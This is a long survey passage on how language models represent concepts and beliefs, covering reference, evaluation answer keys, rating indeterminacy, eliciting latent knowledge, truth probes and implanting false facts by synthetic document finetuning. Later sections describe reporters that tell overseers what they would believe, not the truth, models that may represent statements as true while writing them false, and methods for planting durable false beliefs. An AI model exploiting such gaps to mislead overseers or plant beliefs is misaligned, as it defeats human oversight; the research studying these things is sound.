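*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park et al., 2024) looks for hierarchies of concepts in Gemma and Llama 3. Using more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database of how words are related, it finds that the step from a broad category to a narrower one, such as from "animal" to "bird", is roughly at right angles to the direction for the broad category. The models can therefore encode that something is a bird without changing how strongly they encode that it is an animal.

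Different models also increasingly agree about which things are similar as they get larger, even if some learned from text and others from images, according to *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh and colleagues, 2024). Huh and colleagues suggest that models are converging on a shared statistical picture of reality. Another possible explanation is that developers train them on similar data, in which case the models would also share the data's mistakes.

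*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with people on classic psychological tests of categorisation. The models' broad categories matched human ones fairly well, but their representations were much worse at capturing finer distinctions, such as a robin being a more typical bird than a penguin. So a model that classifies dogs and pebbles as people do may still classify a borderline case, such as viruses, differently.

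Researchers disagree about how much this evidence shows. Goldstein and Levinstein think there is strong evidence that language models represent the world. Millière and Buckner accept Othello-GPT as a convincing case of a simple world model, but they consider it more controversial whether models trained on ordinary text use internal structures that correspond to those in the real world.

### Are these states about anything?

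A sceptic could accept all these experimental results and still deny that a language model's states are about things in the world. The usual argument is the grounding objection. Someone learning a language from a dictionary alone would find that every definition led only to more words. A model trained on text seems to be in the same position, because it has processed the word "virus" millions of times but has never encountered a virus.

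Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, reply that reference, the relation between a word and what it picks out, doesn't require this sort of contact. They imagine a student, Luke, who has read just one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which wrongly credits him with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. If Luke repeats the claim, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel, even though his only substantial belief about "Peano" fits Gödel. The name refers to Peano because Luke got it from a community of speakers whose use of it goes back to Peano. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, it would not be about anyone.

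The words in a model's training text have histories like this too. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that a lack of experience need not stop a model's words from referring, and that the question is whether the model belongs to the relevant community of speakers, which they don't claim to settle. One worry is that a speaker may have to intend to use a name as others do. Mandelkern and Linzen point out that young children refer to things without thinking about reference, so any such intention must require very little, but they leave open whether models can have even that.

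Other philosophers have since tried to answer this worry. Millière and Buckner describe one proposal in which a model's design takes the place of the intention, because developers build models to continue the patterns of use in their training text. Another holds that mechanical repetition is enough to pass on a word's reference. Both proposals have more difficulty explaining how a model can name something new, such as part of a picture it has just drawn with keyboard characters, because there is no earlier use of the name to pass on.

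Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right, a model could refer to things without having the corresponding categories. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but one who points at an elm and calls it a beech has still said something false. Similarly, the chatbot's "Viruses are not living things" could be a claim about viruses even if nothing inside the model distinguishes living things from non-living things.

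It is harder to say whether the activations themselves are about viruses, partly because it is unclear how an internal state could be wrong. If both flies and bees trigger a state in a frog's brain, we could say that the state represents flies and is sometimes mistaken, or that it represents "fly or bee" and is always correct. A common solution is to ask what evolution or learning selected the state to do. Pretraining selects a model's states for predicting words, a function that may have nothing to do with viruses. But Millière and Dimitri Mollo have argued that post-training can change this, because people who rank replies tend to prefer accurate ones. If so, a chatbot's states could be about viruses even if the base model's states were only about text.

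In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that the grounding objection is wrong to start from a theory of how words connect to the world. They are far more confident that ChatGPT can tell us that Paris is the capital of France than they are in any such theory, so they think we should reject a theory that implies it can't. We do reason this way about people, since nobody needs a theory of reference to know that a friend is talking about Paris. But the sceptic thinks that in ChatGPT's case we have observed only text that reads as if it were about Paris, and Cappelen and Dever's argument gives her little reason to change her mind.

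### Could the contents be alien?

Cappelen and Dever also explore the possibility that AI systems have contents that people don't share, although they describe this part of their book as speculative. For example, suppose life expectancy is falling in some town and nobody knows why. An AI system analyses medical records, weather, crime and traffic, and identifies a single factor that links some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent spell of high pressure. We might have no word for this factor, and it might not fit any of our usual categories, such as disease or violence.

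A system could have alien contents even if it wrote in ordinary English. Cappelen and Dever warn that when a system outputs "Lucie is high risk", the output may not mean that Lucie is high risk. The system might be using our words for a category of its own. In more extreme cases, its outputs might not categorize things at all, like a map whose conventions are unlike any that people use.

They find tentative evidence in a 2023 study in which GPT-4 described individual neurons, the basic units of a network, in the older GPT-2 XL. One neuron responded to expressions of certainty, such as "beyond a shadow of a doubt". Another seemed to be associated with truth, skin or sun. Only a small fraction of the descriptions captured much of a neuron's behaviour.

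The rest may have responded to alien categories, but Cappelen and Dever themselves urge caution. Othello-GPT shows why, because its category "mine" is a direction that can run across many neurons. Someone who examined those neurons one at a time might find no pattern in any of them, even though the category is easy to understand.

If a model did have an alien category, people might still be able to learn it. Cappelen and Dever imagine a new word, "gloobish", for whatever feature makes an AI system's red light flash. If we defined the word that way, we could use it without learning anything about the feature. We would want "gloobish" to name the feature itself, as "elm" names elms even when the speaker relies on botanists to identify them. Cappelen and Dever are unsure whether people can rely on a machine in this way. We defer to botanists partly because they know about trees, and an AI system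 may not know anything in that sense.

The unfamiliar categories that researchers have identified in Othello models, such as "mine" and "positions with the same legal moves", are all easy to describe. This is weak evidence against alien contents, because a category that nobody could describe would be very hard to identify. Li and colleagues' linear probes failed to detect even "mine", and their results suggested that the model had no simple representation of the board.

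## When a test and a model divide the world differently

A model has to answer a test in the test's categories, whatever categories it uses internally. An evaluator who offers the options "living" and "not living" has decided that everything is one or the other. Decisions like this amount to a small ontology, even if she has never thought of them that way.

### Categories in the answer key

A test's label set defines the kinds of thing an item can be, and the answer key assigns each item to one of them. A forced-choice instruction, which tells the model to pick exactly one label, rules out replies such as "both" or "it depends". Rubrics for open-ended replies also contain categories. For example, a rubric that gives a point for "explains that viruses are not alive because they have no metabolism" depends on a definition of life based on metabolism.

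Suppose a model treats being alive as a matter of degree. In its longer replies it puts bacteria near one end of a scale, pebbles at the other and viruses somewhere between, because viruses evolve but have no metabolism. An evaluator then asks whether a virus is living or not living, allows only those two answers, and counts "not living" as correct. If the model writes "partly", it scores zero. If it writes "not living", it gets the mark, but the answer misrepresents how it sorts things. If it writes "living", it scores zero, as would a model that has confused viruses with bacteria, although it may agree with the evaluator about every fact.

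### Wrong, different or unclear

When a model answers "living" and the answer key has "not living", the model may have got a fact wrong. It may instead have the facts right but draw the boundary of life elsewhere, or it may have taken "living" in a sense the evaluator didn't intend because the question was ambiguous. Adding one test question for each explanation helps to tell them apart.

| Explanation | Extra item | Result that supports it |
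|---|---|---|
| Error of fact | "Can a virus make proteins without a host cell?" | The model answers "yes", which is false |
| Different category scheme | "Which of these are living: a mule, a dormant seed, a *Rickettsia* bacterium, a virus, a salt crystal?" | The answers follow a consistent rule that differs from the key's |
| Ambiguous question | The original question, once after a paragraph on metabolism and once after a paragraph on evolution | The answer changes to suit the paragraph |

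Before trying any of these, the evaluator should repeat the original question to check whether the answer was due to chance. Even models that developers use as judges rate the same item differently from run to run. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) measured how often this happens and recommends using such models only with proper precautions.

The explanations can also overlap, because an error of fact can produce a different classification. For example, a model might exclude viruses from living things because it has wrongly learned that they have no genes. A model that changes its answer after a paragraph on evolution may just be agreeing with the prompt. To check, the evaluator can give the model a definition of life and see whether it applies it correctly, then do the same with a rival definition.

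How she should score the answer depends on the explanation. If the model made a factual error, it should lose the mark. If the question was ambiguous, she should rewrite or drop it. A different category scheme is harder to score, because the right mark depends on what the test is for. A model that will drill students from a textbook should lose the mark for departing from the book's classification, but the same answer doesn't show that the model is bad at biology.

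### What counts as a believable human?

Assumptions that an evaluator shares with a model are harder to notice than a crude choice such as "living or not living". Haghighi, Landay and colleagues (2025) looked for some of these assumptions in *Ontologies in Design*. They use "ontology" more loosely than Quine would have, to cover whatever a system allows people to think or talk about. When they asked GPT-4o for a picture of a tree, it drew an isolated trunk with symmetrical branches and no visible roots. When the prompt added that the user came from Iran, the style changed but the tree was much the same. A botanist who studies how fungi connect the roots of different trees might have drawn the tree differently.

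In their first exercise, the researchers put 14 questions to four chatbots: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Copilot and Bard. GPT-4 and Bard answered "What is a human?" with several definitions, including biological and cultural ones, but all of them started from a separate individual organism. Bard described people as interconnected beings only after the researchers told it to consider non-Western views. The chatbots also tended to name individual Western schools of philosophy but group others under headings like "Indigenous ontologies".

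This is weak evidence about any particular chatbot, and Haghighi and colleagues do not present it as an audit. They asked each question once, so they couldn't tell a chatbot's usual answer from a chance one, and developers have since replaced all four systems. Some questions also asked the chatbots directly about their own ontologies, which Köhler and Neuhaus found tends to produce textbook answers. The study is more useful for showing that the chatbots could describe alternatives but didn't until asked. If the answer key also started from the separate organism, the chatbots would get full marks and the evaluator would never notice the assumption.

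The second exercise examined a program called Generative Agents, in which a language model controls 25 characters in a simulated world. Haghighi and colleagues read its documentation and code to see what assumptions about people were built into it. Each character has a store of memories, which the software retrieves according to scores for relevance, recency and importance. A break-up scores much higher for importance than eating breakfast. Dreams get no score, because the software records only what happens while a character is awake. Each character also has a one-paragraph description of who they are, which never changes. If a user sets fire to the stove of a character called Isabella, she may change her plans for the day, but her description stays the same.

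The program's designers tested whether its characters behaved believably, and compared them with human crowdworkers who played the same parts. The complete program scored higher than the crowdworkers. Haghighi and colleagues suggest that the test penalised lapses of memory, which real people often have, or that the crowdworkers struggled to act like characters who plan every step in advance. On either explanation, the program scored higher because it met the test's criteria better, not because it behaved more like a human, so the score would lack construct validity as a measure of human likeness.

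Haghighi and colleagues recommend examining systems from four angles, which they call orientations. Pluralism concerns whether a system allows more than one way of understanding reality. Groundedness concerns whether it presents those ways as particular people live them or as stereotypes. Liveliness concerns whether its categories can change over time. Enactment concerns the gap between what designers or chatbots describe and what they do. For instance, people can be seen as communities of organisms that include their gut microbes, but none of the four chatbots used any such idea of a human when answering the other questions.

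Enactment is the easiest of the four orientations to turn into a test. An evaluator can ask a model to explain a category and then give it a task where the category should make a difference, as with the list of organisms in seawater. The other three are better suited to criticising a test's design than to scoring a model.

### Does the evaluator still have a standard?

If there are many legitimate ways to divide up the world, it may seem that a model can never be wrong, because any mistake could be the correct answer in another scheme. Haghighi and colleagues don't offer evaluators a standard for deciding when a model is wrong. They admit that it is unclear how anyone could group people's responses by ontology without caricaturing the groups.

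But even when several schemes are acceptable, not every answer is. Biologists disagree about whether viruses are alive, but no definition they are debating would count a teaspoon as alive. Once someone has chosen a definition, whether viruses meet it is what Carnap would call an internal question, and a model can get it wrong. Evaluators can usually choose a scheme based on the purpose of the evaluation. If a hospital wants a model to flag infections treatable with antibiotics, the model needs to separate bacteria from viruses. A model that groups them together as "microbes" fails at that task, even if the category is acceptable elsewhere.

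This reply works less well for a public benchmark, whose users have different purposes. The evaluator could then publish a score under each defensible key. If a model ranks the same under all of them, the dispute about categories doesn't affect the comparison. If its rank changes, people who choose a model by its rank need to know which key suits their purpose.

### Ratings with more than one right answer

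Publishing several scores requires knowing which labels are defensible, but most datasets record only the one label that each human rater picked. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study what goes wrong when developers use such data to choose a judge model in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. Rating indeterminacy occurs when a rater could reasonably give an item more than one label. They propose replacing the forced choice with a response set, in which the rater marks every label she finds reasonable.

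Suppose 100 biologists have to label viruses, and 70 choose "not living" while 30 choose "living". (These numbers are invented.) We can't tell from this how many of them would accept "living" as a reasonable label. Let β be the probability that someone who chose "not living" would also have accepted "living". Then the share who accept "living" is

0.30 + 0.70β.

For the same forced choices, the share is 30% if β is 0 and 65% if β is 0.5. In the second case, a majority accept a label that most did not choose.

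Whether 65% is enough depends on what the ratings are for. In Guerdan and colleagues' framework, the user sets a threshold, such as counting a label as correct if at least half of raters would accept it. Someone filtering out toxic messages might set it much lower and remove any message that at least a fifth of raters would accept calling toxic.

The experiments covered 11 rating tasks, such as judging whether a summary is fluent or consistent with its source. The judges were commercial models from around 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each judge rated every item ten times under forced-choice instructions and ten times with response sets, and the researchers used these ratings to estimate its β for each task. β varied widely between judges, ranging from 0.1 to 0.53 on the fluency of summaries.

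Guerdan and colleagues then selected judges in the standard way, by how well their forced choices agreed with people's, and tested them on filtering outputs or estimating how common a property was. These judges performed up to 31% worse than judges selected using response sets. On the fluency task, GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked first on one standard measure, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least biased estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo instead added 0.28 to the error, on a scale from 0 to 1.

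These figures show only how much damage indeterminacy could do. The datasets contained no response sets from people, so the researchers assumed values of β for the human raters, taken from the range they had estimated for the judges. When the assumed β was below about 0.2 to 0.3, the best forced-choice measure did nearly as well as the researchers' own. Someone would have to collect response sets from real raters to find out how often β is higher than that.

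In the simulations, 100 items with both kinds of rating were enough to recover most of the benefit. The method doesn't extend to judges that give marks on a continuous scale, such as 1 to 100. Guerdan and colleagues also recommend avoiding the problem where possible by adding a clearly defined "maybe" option. For viruses, the evaluator could define it as "some standard definitions of life include them and others do not", so that the model with a graded category has an accurate option to choose.

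### The diamond in the vault

All of these remedies rely on people who can tell which answers are defensible. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), consider what happens when people can't. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond by operating a vault full of machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, receives camera footage and a plan of action, and predicts what the camera will show next. People approve the plan if the predicted footage looks good.

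But the footage also looks good if a thief swaps the diamond for a convincing fake. To predict such footage accurately, the predictor would probably have to represent the swap internally. ARC therefore wants to train another part of the system, the reporter, to use the predictor's internal state to answer questions like "Is the diamond still in the room?"

People can train the reporter only on scenes they understand well enough to label. Two different reporters would score perfectly on those scenes. A direct translator finds what the predictor's state implies about the diamond and expresses it in human terms. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the footage. They give the same answer whenever the person would be right, so a perfect score in training doesn't show which one the developers have trained. If a thief swaps the diamond for a perfect fake, the translator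 reports that the diamond is gone, and the simulator reports that it is still there. Mistakes in the training labels favour the simulator, because it reproduces them.

Direct translation is easy if the model's categories map simply onto human ones. Suppose the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, while a person thinks of the diamond as "in the vault" or "out of the country". The reporter only has to find the diamond's coordinates and check which region they fall in. Translating Othello-GPT's "mine" into "black" is simpler still. But a predictor might use categories that don't map so neatly onto ours. Ontology identification is the problem of finding the correspondence in such cases. The contest page *Prizes for ELK proposals* states that ARC assumes such a correspondence exists.

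One idea is to favour simpler reporters during training. A human simulator needs a complete model of how people draw conclusions, while a translator needs only a sort of dictionary. But the dictionary gets longer as the predictor gets larger and its categories less familiar, while the human simulator stays the same size, so at some point the simulator becomes the simpler of the two. Penalising reporters for long computations has a similar problem, though Christiano and colleagues think a well-chosen set of training questions might overcome it.

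They reject a strategy if they can think of any plausible situation in which it would fail. This standard is demanding, so a strategy that fails it might still work on the models people actually build.

ARC later offered prizes for new proposals. One was to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's state, which a human simulator seems to ignore. ARC's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which a simulator could use the predictor's state as a source of randomness to choose among stories that fit the footage. Another entry, *elk contest submission route understanding through the human*, would make the predictor rely on the reporter's answers, so that a human simulator would deprive it of information it needs. This confines the predictor to human categories, which would presumably make its predictions worse where other categories work better.

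The research group EleutherAI studied the problem in real trained models. A few years after ARC's report, EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* still said that researchers had no surefire way to understand what their models believe.

Even a complete solution might not help with viruses, because Christiano and colleagues deliberately set borderline cases aside and consider only clear-cut questions, such as where a diamond is. The online discussion *implications of automated ontology identification* raises a related puzzle. If a reporter trained only on clear, factual questions could also settle questions that depend on human values, where would it have got the information about those values? One participant replies that the information came from assuming that a true boundary exists. With viruses, part of the disagreement is about whether there is such a boundary.

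A judge model trained on experts' marks raises much the same problem as the reporter. If it agrees with the experts on 95% of the essays they have checked, it may be assessing the essays or predicting the experts' marks. A school can use it to save time on essays its teachers could mark themselves without knowing which it is doing. But a laboratory that wants such a model to check proofs too long for any mathematician to follow does need to know, and the 95% agreement rate is consistent with both.

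## Belief as an internal state

A laboratory that wants to know whether its judge model checks proofs or only predicts marks could try to find out what the model takes to be true as it processes a proof. The laboratory would be looking for beliefs in the sense of the representational account, which the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske defended. On this account, to believe something is to have an internal state that represents it as true and guides behaviour in the right way.

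The second condition is necessary because people represent many things they don't believe. The man who packs an umbrella because of the clouds also represents rain when he reads a novel set in a storm, but reading it doesn't lead him to pack one.

People also have beliefs they aren't currently thinking about. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a model's weights might store such beliefs, while its activations would correspond to the beliefs in use at the moment. But the weights stay fixed after training, which is a problem if, as the philosopher Grace Helton has argued, someone who cannot give up an opinion in response to strong evidence doesn't really believe it. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that evidence in the prompt can change a model's activations, and with them its answers. Although this change lasts only as long as the conversation, people also forget things they have learned.

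### What it takes to represent the world

Goldstein and Levinstein take conditions from several philosophical theories of representation and ask whether language models meet them.

On informational theories, a state represents something only if it carries information about it. On Dretske's strict definition, a state carries the information that there is a fire only if, given the state and normal background conditions, a fire is certain. Other philosophers require only that the state make a fire more likely. Probes provide evidence that a language model's internal states carry information. Linear probes have recovered the locations of places and the dates of events from the activations of Llama 2, which had learned about them only from text. But carrying information isn't enough for belief, since smoke carries information about fire and has no beliefs.

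Fodor added that a representation must affect what the system does. Researchers test this by changing activations, as in the Othello experiments, or by tracing the steps from a prompt to a reply. Researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming verse and found that it activated features for possible rhyming words before it wrote the line leading up to them.

Fodor also thought that representations must interact as beliefs do in ordinary reasoning. On this point, Goldstein and Levinstein cite an experiment in which Shai and colleagues trained transformers on sequences produced by a process with hidden states. The transformers' activations came to encode the probability of each hidden state, given the sequence so far. Goldstein and Levinstein regard these as, in effect, credences, though the probabilities concern an artificial process and not the wider world.

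According to structural theories, representations are like maps, whose symbols are related to one another in the same way as the places they stand for. GPT-3 did well on a test of whether it represents colours like this. After seeing examples that matched names for reds with numerical colour codes, it could match names for blues with their codes, as if it had already encoded how the colours relate to one another. But structure alone doesn't determine what a state is about, because different things can share a structure, just as a map of one island would fit any other island of the same shape.

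Teleological theories are based instead on what evolution or learning selected a state to do. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training counts as selection in this sense because it keeps the weights that reduce error. They doubt it matters that training adjustments, unlike mutations, are not random.

A system can meet these conditions to different degrees. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of them slightly, and they think language models meet them to a higher degree. They don't conclude that models have beliefs, because the evidence that these representations guide behaviour the way beliefs do is much weaker.

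They take the problem of instability most seriously. If a state guides the model's answer after one prompt but not after a slightly different one, the state is hard to call a belief. They suggest two possible replies. Each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own beliefs, which is close to Chalmers's view. Or a model might have stable beliefs that it doesn't always express, perhaps because it has a stable goal such as pleasing the user. Asking the model more questions is a poor way to test the second reply, since almost any pattern of answers would fit some combination of beliefs and reasons for hiding them. A better test would use evidence of what the model takes to be true that doesn't depend on what it writes.

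### Two early truth probes

There is some reason to expect that such evidence exists. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) point out that an investor who cares only about profit still needs accurate beliefs about companies. Similarly, a model trained only to predict text might predict it better if it distinguished true statements from false ones. Whether any model does this is an empirical question, and they tested two methods that other researchers had proposed for answering it.

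Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell collected 6,084 statements labelled as true or false, about half of them true, on six topics such as animals, cities and inventions. They gave each statement to OPT-6.7b, a language model from Facebook, and recorded the activations for the last token, which can depend on all the earlier words. They trained their probe, a small neural network that received only these activations, to produce a number from 0 to 1, close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. To check that the probe had not just learned about particular topics, they trained it on five of them and tested it on the sixth.

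Collin Burns and colleagues wanted a method that needed no labels. Theirs, Contrast-Consistent Search, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. It works as follows:

1. Write pairs of statements, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat".
2. Give both to the model and record the activations for the last token of each. Rescale the activations for the plain statements and for the negated ones separately, so that the probe can't easily tell which contain "not".
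3. Train a probe to give each statement a number from 0 to 1, so that the two numbers in a pair add up to about 1 but are far apart.

A loss function measures how badly the probe does at the third step. For a plain statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻, it has two parts:

consistency loss = (1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))²

confidence loss = (the smaller of p(x⁺) and p(x⁻))²

The first part is zero when the two numbers add up to 1. On its own, it would allow the probe to output 0.5 for everything, which is consistent but useless. The second part, the confidence loss, penalises this because it is 0.25 when both outputs are 0.5. Training minimises the sum of the two parts, averaged over all the pairs.

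The loss doesn't depend on which statements are true, and it doesn't reward the probe for matching the model's degree of confidence. Suppose the probe gives 0.6 to "Viruses are alive" and 0.4 to "Viruses are not alive". Its loss is 0.16, and giving 0.99 and 0.01 instead would reduce this to 0.0001, however uncertain the model might be. So a probe of this kind could at best show which side the model takes, not whether the chatbot's 80% matches a credence.

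Burns and colleagues reported accuracy that was often above 80%, slightly higher than when they asked the models whether a statement was true. This suggested that models sometimes represent a statement as true but write that it is false. Accuracy was lower, at 62%, for GPT-J, the only model they tested with the same basic design as ChatGPT.

### Failure on negated sentences

Levinstein and Herrmann repeated both methods on LLaMA 30b, a larger model from Meta. Azaria and Mitchell's method seemed to work at first, with the probes classifying between 69% and 97% of statements correctly, depending on the topic and the layer. The statements included very few negations, so Levinstein and Herrmann added some, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would get 50% right.

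| Layer of the model | Scientific facts | Negated facts, no negations in training | Negated facts, after more training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 83% | 41% | 53% |
| Fourth from last | 82% | 37% | 57% |
| Eighth from last | 81% | 37% | 60% |

A probe that ignored "not" would have been right on the negated facts about as often as it was wrong on the original ones, a little under 20% of the time. These probes did better than that but worse than chance. The results in the last column are more damaging because the probes' training had covered both the facts and the grammar of negation. Levinstein and Herrmann had trained them on the original version of every fact and on 550 negated statements about companies, yet the probes still did only slightly better than chance.

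Contrast-Consistent Search did no better. The probes achieved very low losses, but their accuracy was between 50% and 57%. At the fourth layer from the end, the average output was 0.99 for plain statements and 0.01 for negated ones, although only about half of each were true. The probe had learned to detect the word "not", which is enough to achieve a low loss. Burns and colleagues used rescaling to prevent this, but it did not work on these sentences. Levinstein and Herrmann used simpler pairs than the film reviews and other long texts in the original study, and they accept that better rescaling might solve this particular problem.

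### What else correlates with truth

They think a deeper problem would remain. An image classifier trained on photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand may learn to recognise grass and sand instead of the animals, and will then call a cow on a beach a camel. A truth probe can go wrong in the same way, but it is harder to correct. Researchers can only train it on statements they can label with confidence, and for those statements truth coincides with many other properties, which might include being easy to check online, accepted by scientists or printed in textbooks. A probe that tracked any of these properties would do well when tested on such statements.

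Training the probe without labels doesn't help, because these properties can be as consistent as truth. For any property P, the probability that a statement is true and has P, plus the probability that it is false or lacks P, equals 1. A probe that detected "true and commonly believed" could therefore have zero consistency loss.

If a probe classifies "Viruses are not alive" as true, the model may believe the statement, or the probe may be tracking what textbooks contain. We could separate these explanations by testing statements that are true but missing from textbooks, or in textbooks but false, as long as we knew which statements those were. We can't test the probe on the virus statement because there is no agreed answer to whether viruses are alive. A probe that tracks what people believe resembles the human simulator in ARC's vault example, which also gives the right answer whenever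 people would.

Levinstein and Herrmann add that a probe's output may be accurate without being the model's opinion. They imagine someone whose uncle is always wrong about share prices, and who forecasts the opposite of whatever the uncle says. The forecasts are good and depend entirely on the uncle, but the uncle doesn't believe them or act on them when he buys shares. A probe can likewise combine any information in the activations, including information the model never uses.

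### Four criteria for a belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria that an internal state should meet before we call it belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. All four come in degrees, and the better a state meets them, the more useful it is to describe the state as a belief.

To be accurate, a state must mostly match the facts on questions where we expect the model to know the answers. Herrmann and Levinstein require this because beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model succeeds at its tasks. Whatever the Contrast-Consistent Search probes found in LLaMA fails this test, with accuracy close to 50%. One objection is that a believer can be wrong about nearly everything. A model trained only on a fictional encyclopaedia might have reasonable beliefs that were almost all false. Herrmann and Levinstein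 concede that a standard of reasonableness might suit such a model better, but they prefer accuracy for ordinary models because it is much easier to check. However, we can check accuracy only on settled questions, and many of the questions on which we'd most like to know what a model believes are unsettled.

Coherence requires the state to be roughly consistent. If the model represents "Paris is in France" as true, it should represent "Paris is not in France" as false, and rewording a sentence without changing its meaning should make no difference. The state should also extend to combinations, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French". Azaria and Mitchell's probes fail this criterion, since adding "not" to a sentence often left their output unchanged when it should have reversed it. People aren't perfectly coherent either, so the criterion can't require perfect coherence. The more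 serious objection is that many states other than belief would also meet it, as the argument about P shows.

The third criterion, uniformity, is that the model should represent truth in the same way whatever the subject. Researchers could then train a probe on the locations of cities and use it on questions whose answers they don't know. In 2023 Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found evidence against uniformity. The direction that separated true from false statements about cities seemed to differ from the direction for negated statements about the same cities. But a believer may not need a uniform format. A model might keep track of truth with one method for geography and another for arithmetic. Herrmann and Levinstein agree that such a model would have beliefs in some sense. They include the criterion mainly for practical reasons, since researchers would have no systematic way to find these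 beliefs.

Later results are more encouraging. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) describes work by Marks and Tegmark indicating that sufficiently large models have a clear linear structure for truth that generalises across datasets. It also describes a study by Bürger and colleagues, who found two directions where earlier researchers had looked for one. One direction separates true from false statements in general, including statements on topics absent from the probe's training data. The other depends on whether a statement is affirmative or negated. This would explain the early failures, because a probe trained only on affirmative statements can't separate the two directions. It doesn't answer the objection about textbooks, since a direction for "widely accepted" could generalise across topics and negations just as well.

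The last criterion, use, requires the model to draw on the state when it works out what to write. The uncle's case fails it because he ignores the forecasts. To test for use, Marks and Tegmark asked a model whether statements were true or false, altered the activations that seemed to encode truth, and checked whether its answers changed. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a possible broader test. Suppose a model recommends taking an umbrella rather than a newspaper on a rainy day. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, and it then recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that representation.

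This criterion is hard to apply because we usually don't know what a model would do with a given belief. When researchers change whether a model represents a subject as plural, they can predict its choice between "is" and "are". Beliefs don't allow such simple predictions, because an honest speaker and a liar can hold the same belief and say opposite things. And if changing an internal state changes a model's answer to "True or false?", that is only weak evidence that the same state would affect its advice, essays or code.

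Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether any model has a state that meets all four criteria. They also say little about how beliefs should persist or change over time, although we would be puzzled by a person whose opinions on geography changed from one day to the next for no reason.

### How deeply can a model hold a false fact?

Researchers can try to give a model new beliefs instead of searching for ones it may already have. Because they choose the facts, they know what to look for. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this in *Believe It or Not* with false facts of varying plausibility. Some were easy to accept, such as the claim that the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022. Others were subtle technical errors, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The least plausible contradicted basic science, such as the claim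 that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

They compared three ways of implanting the facts in Llama 3.3 70B. The first was a persuasive system prompt, chosen from 20 that another model had written. The second was editing the specific parts of the model associated with a fact. The third was synthetic document finetuning, or training the model further on invented news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat the fact as true. They used 40,000 documents for each fact, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages so that the model wouldn't bring up the fact in unrelated conversations.

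Slocum and colleagues then measured what they call belief depth, the degree to which an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in pretraining. They checked whether the model applied the fact in new situations, whether it kept to the fact when challenged, and whether its activations resembled those for true statements. For example, after implanting the claim that people bake cakes at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a bakery, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. None of these prompts mentions the temperature for cakes, but someone who believed the false figure would probably use it.

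Editing did poorly throughout. Prompted models and models trained on documents both applied most of the facts in new situations, and differed only when Slocum and colleagues challenged them. The researchers told each model that it had recently been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, and had a second model argue against the fact over four turns. The prompted models often gave up the fact, while the models trained on documents usually kept to it and sometimes tried to persuade the second model, although they were less consistent about the most absurd facts. In a separate experiment with Qwen3-32B, which writes out its reasoning, extra reasoning made almost no difference.

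Sometimes a model seemed to believe a claim in one setting but not in another. The model trained on the inverse cube law applied it when solving physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the errors in a passage. On the representational account, this behaviour could mean that the model had two conflicting states, or that it had learned a formula for physics problems without believing it.

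Slocum and colleagues first trained a truth probe on ordinary true and false statements and applied it to the implanted facts. For all but the most absurd facts, both prompting and document training usually led the probe to classify the false claim as true and the correct one as false. By this measure, the prompted models believed the false claims, even though they often abandoned them a few turns later.

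A stricter test showed a difference between the two methods. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and included 20 other true facts that they had not implanted. For each of the 60 facts, they trained a new probe on the other 59 to tell false from true, then tested it on the one left out. The probe identified most of the false facts, but it failed on the most plausible ones implanted by document training, including all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. The probe found no single direction that separated these facts from the model's ordinary knowledge.

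A probe's ability to tell a fact apart from others doesn't show that the model disbelieves it. Slocum and colleagues found that their invented documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages, and they suspect the probe relied on this difference. A person might also remember a fact as something odd she once read and still believe it.

A more recent paper, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), tests a compromise between prompting and training on each fact. Its method trains a model on documents about many invented facts, with each document's relevant fact stated in the prompt, so that the model learns to treat facts in the prompt as true. This worked better than prompting the original model, but the resulting beliefs withstood several turns of push-back less well than those of models trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact.

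These experiments compare implanted facts with a model's ordinary knowledge, so they can't show that ordinary knowledge consists of beliefs. A sceptic could reply that document training just produces more of whatever the model already had. The experiments still matter for some evaluations. Suppose a developer implants a false step in the instructions for making a dangerous substance, so that the model can't help anyone make it. If an evaluator only asks the model to recite the instructions, a fragile fact and a deeply held one will get the same score. She also needs items that challenge the fact and items that depend on it indirectly, because a persistent user might argue the model back to the truth.

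### Does internal evidence need behaviour?

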